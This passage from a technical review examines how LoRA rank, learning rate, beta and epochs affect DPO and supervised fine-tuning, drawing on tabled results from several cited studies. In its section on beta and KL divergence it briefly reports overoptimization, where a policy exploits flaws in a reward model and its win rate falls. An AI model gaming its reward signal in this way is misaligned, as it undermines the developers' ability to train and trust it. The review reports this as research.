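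Larger LoRTA ranks did not steadily improve DPO. The held-out loss went up and down as rank increased, and at rank 2 it was worse than LoRA's, although the MT-Bench score was better. In supervised training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, the loss fell steadily as Hounie and colleagues added parameters. This fits the earlier argument that SFT needs more capacity than DPO. But they had not tuned the DPO settings for each rank, and they suggest that more tuning might smooth out the results. Some of the unevenness may therefore come from learning rates that suited certain ranks better than others.

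### How the best learning rate changes with rank

The most detailed evidence on rank and learning rate comes from supervised training, not DPO. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) mainly studied Muon, an alternative to the Adam optimizer, but ran the same experiments with Adam. They tested nine ranks from 2 to 512, set alpha to twice the rank, and chose the learning rate separately for each rank.

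Under the theory of Chen and colleagues described earlier, quadrupling the rank should halve the best learning rate when alpha rises in proportion to rank. The last column applies that rule, starting from 10⁻³ at rank 2. The other columns show the best learning rates for LoRA with Adam on three tasks. The first two tasks use Llama 2 7B, and the third trains an image model to recognize types of car.

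| Rank | Mathematics | Programming | Car images | Rule, starting from 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 512 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The rule predicts that the best learning rate falls 16-fold from rank 2 to rank 512. It fell 10-fold for programming, 33-fold for the car images and 14-fold for mathematics, which is close to the prediction. At rank 2, the best rate in each sweep was the highest that Qu and colleagues tried, so the true best rates could be higher and the falls larger.

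In a DPO sweep with alpha set to twice the rank, a single learning rate would therefore favour some ranks over others. Based on the mathematics figures, a rate that suits rank 8 would be about five times too high for rank 128. The ToolEmu and Ministral sweeps kept alpha fixed, which should make a single rate fairer across ranks, according to the same theory.

### The ten-times rule

The usual starting point for adapter DPO is Thinking Machines' rule of setting the learning rate to about ten times the full-parameter rate, although the rule does not come from DPO experiments. Qu and colleagues also tuned both LoRA and full-parameter training, using rank 8 and an alpha of 16 for LoRA, and found a much wider range of ratios between the two learning rates.

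| Model and tasks | Best full-parameter rate | Best LoRA rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, five language tests | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ | 5 to 20 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics and programming | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 |
| Llama 2 7B, general instructions | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 25 |
| CLIP, six image tests | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻³ | 50 to 100 |

The low rank explains part of this. In the mathematics experiments, the ratio falls from 100 at rank 2 to 10 at rank 64 and 7 at rank 512. But rank doesn't explain all of it, since the ratio was still 50 at rank 16 with an alpha of 32, the same alpha that Thinking Machines used. The studies also differ in model, data, batch size and choice of adapted layers, any of which might matter. The image adapters, for example, covered only a few types of layer.

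For DPO, the evidence is the partial check by Ferrara and colleagues described earlier. The best learning rate in the Ministral sweep, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is 40 times the full-parameter rate in the Zephyr recipe and 10 times the one Ai2 chose for OLMo 2. Both ratios are only a rough guide, because neither recipe used the same model or data as the sweep.

In the Ministral sweep, a learning rate four times below the best one reduced accuracy by 3.2 points. If the right ratio for some DPO experiment is 50 and the experimenter uses 10, the adapter's learning rate is five times too low, and accuracy could fall by about as much. That is more than the 1.6-point gap between LoRA and full-parameter DPO in Feng and Yang's GPT-2 experiment. A comparison that uses the ten-times rule without a sweep around it can therefore produce a gap of this size from the choice of learning rate alone.

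Tuning the learning rate does not always close the gap between LoRA and full-parameter training. In supervised training with tuned rates, rank-8 LoRA scored 59.6% on mathematics against 61.7% for full-parameter training, and 27.9% on programming against 35.6%. On mathematics, LoRA continued to improve at higher ranks. DPO might show the same pattern on a dataset that requires as much new skill as learning to program, but with most preference data the model learns to choose among things it can already do.

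### Beta, KL divergence and win rate

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied drift more directly. They trained models of several sizes with DPO and related methods, varied beta, and compared each policy's KL divergence from the reference with its win rate. Win rate declined at higher KL, much as it does in RLHF when a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. The decline often began before the end of the first epoch.

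So more drift can mean a better or a worse policy, depending on whether a run has passed its peak. This complicates any comparison between adapter and full-parameter DPO at the end of training. If the full-parameter run has passed its peak and the adapter run has just reached its own, the adapter will look better, apparently because it drifted less. Stopping the full-parameter run earlier might have given the same result.

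Their study did not compare adapters with full-parameter training, so it is unclear whether the peak comes at the same KL for both. Measuring KL for an adapter would take fairly little compute, because switching the adapter off gives the reference model. In the ToolEmu grid, the policies had already generated thousands of test answers, so this would have added two forward passes per answer.

### LoRA as a substitute for the KL penalty

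Some people expect an adapter to limit drift by itself, because it restricts how the weights can change. Hounie and colleagues mention this as a general benefit of such methods and cite Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), who tested LoRA in RLHF.

Sun and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train LLaMA 7B with a LoRA adapter. They varied the penalty that normally keeps the policy near the reference model, and found that removing it did not harm the win rate on AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction following. They also found that PPO made answers less factual, but that LoRA largely avoided this.

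This may not carry over to DPO. In PPO, the policy generates its own answers during training and a reward model scores them. If the answers turn into nonsense, the reward can fall and correct the policy. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so its loss doesn't directly measure the quality of what the policy now generates.

PPO also differs from DPO in that a developer can remove the penalty and still have a reward to maximize. In DPO, beta is part of the loss, and setting it to zero makes the loss constant, which leaves no gradient to train on. With beta very close to zero, training continues, but with the nearly equal weights and unchecked margins described earlier.

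The DPO sweeps also give some evidence against the idea that a low-rank adapter provides enough restraint by itself. In the ToolEmu grid, halving beta with a rank-16 adapter increased both the safety gain and the loss of helpfulness, whereas changing beta should have had little effect if the adapter were enough. In the small-batch Zephyr reruns, models trained with an adapter and a beta of 0.01 also moved far from the reference. Low rank may still provide some restraint, but these results suggest that it does not replace a sensible beta and learning rate.

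### Retained accuracy does not prove small drift

A benchmark score can stay the same while the model changes a great deal. A multiple-choice test typically records only which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a change that leaves that option on top does not affect the score. Gains on some questions can also offset losses on others in the average.

In the mathematics experiments of Qu and colleagues, the measured damage from training depended heavily on the choice of test. After supervised training on mathematics with LoRA and Adam, Llama 2 7B had lost only 0.1 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but 17.8 points on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions.

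| Test | Before training | Full-parameter | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 78.7 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.0 | 36.3 | 37.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.8 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Average | 63.5 | 56.8 | 57.7 |

LoRA's scores fell slightly less on average, but more on ARC-Easy. Qu and colleagues wanted to measure forgetting, so the averages leave out two tests on which training had improved the scores, although those improvements also indicate that the model changed.

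They also found that forgetting rose steadily with rank when they used LoRA and Adam at a fixed learning rate. This suggests that a low rank protects the model, although if alpha was again twice the rank, some of the extra forgetting may come from the larger steps at higher ranks. Separating the two causes would require comparing the ranks at their own best learning rates, or at equal scores on mathematics.

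A run that scores lower on the trained task has not necessarily forgotten less or stayed closer to the original model. With full-parameter training, Muon scored 57.4% on mathematics, compared with 61.7% for Adam. Muon's average on the other tests was also lower, at 55.4 compared with 56.8, and its weights had moved more than twice as far from their starting values as Adam's.

### Effects of each setting

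The ratings in the last column concern how far each result can be relied on for adapter DPO.

| Setting changed | Effect on alignment strength | Effect on drift | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, 0.1 to 0.05 | Safety gain about a quarter larger in the ToolEmu grid; accuracy 1.9 points lower on Ministral-8B | KL not measured; safety training cost more helpfulness | Moderate for ToolEmu (four models, three seeds); weak for Ministral (one run) |
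| Beta, 0.1 to 0.01 | Accuracy 3.6 points lower on Ministral-8B | Not measured in the sweep; in theory, allows more | Weak: one run |
| Rank, 16 to 64, alpha fixed | Little change | Not measured | Moderate: four models and three seeds, but one learning rate |
| Rank, 8 to 32, alpha fixed | Accuracy 2.7 points higher on Ministral-8B | Not measured | Weak: one run per rank |
| Rank, with alpha twice the rank | Mathematics scores rise with rank when the learning rate is tuned | More forgetting at a fixed rate, perhaps from larger steps | Good for supervised training; indirect for DPO |
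| Learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | Best at 2 × 10⁻⁵; 3 to 4 points lower at either end | Not measured | Weak: one run per rate |
| Epochs, 1 to 3 | Accuracy 3.9 points higher on Ministral-8B | Not measured in the sweep; in other DPO runs, quality often declined within one epoch as KL grew | Weak for the gain; stronger for the decline, but not specific to adapters |
| No KL penalty, LoRA with PPO | No loss of win rate | Win rate alone does not show it | Indirect: a different training method |
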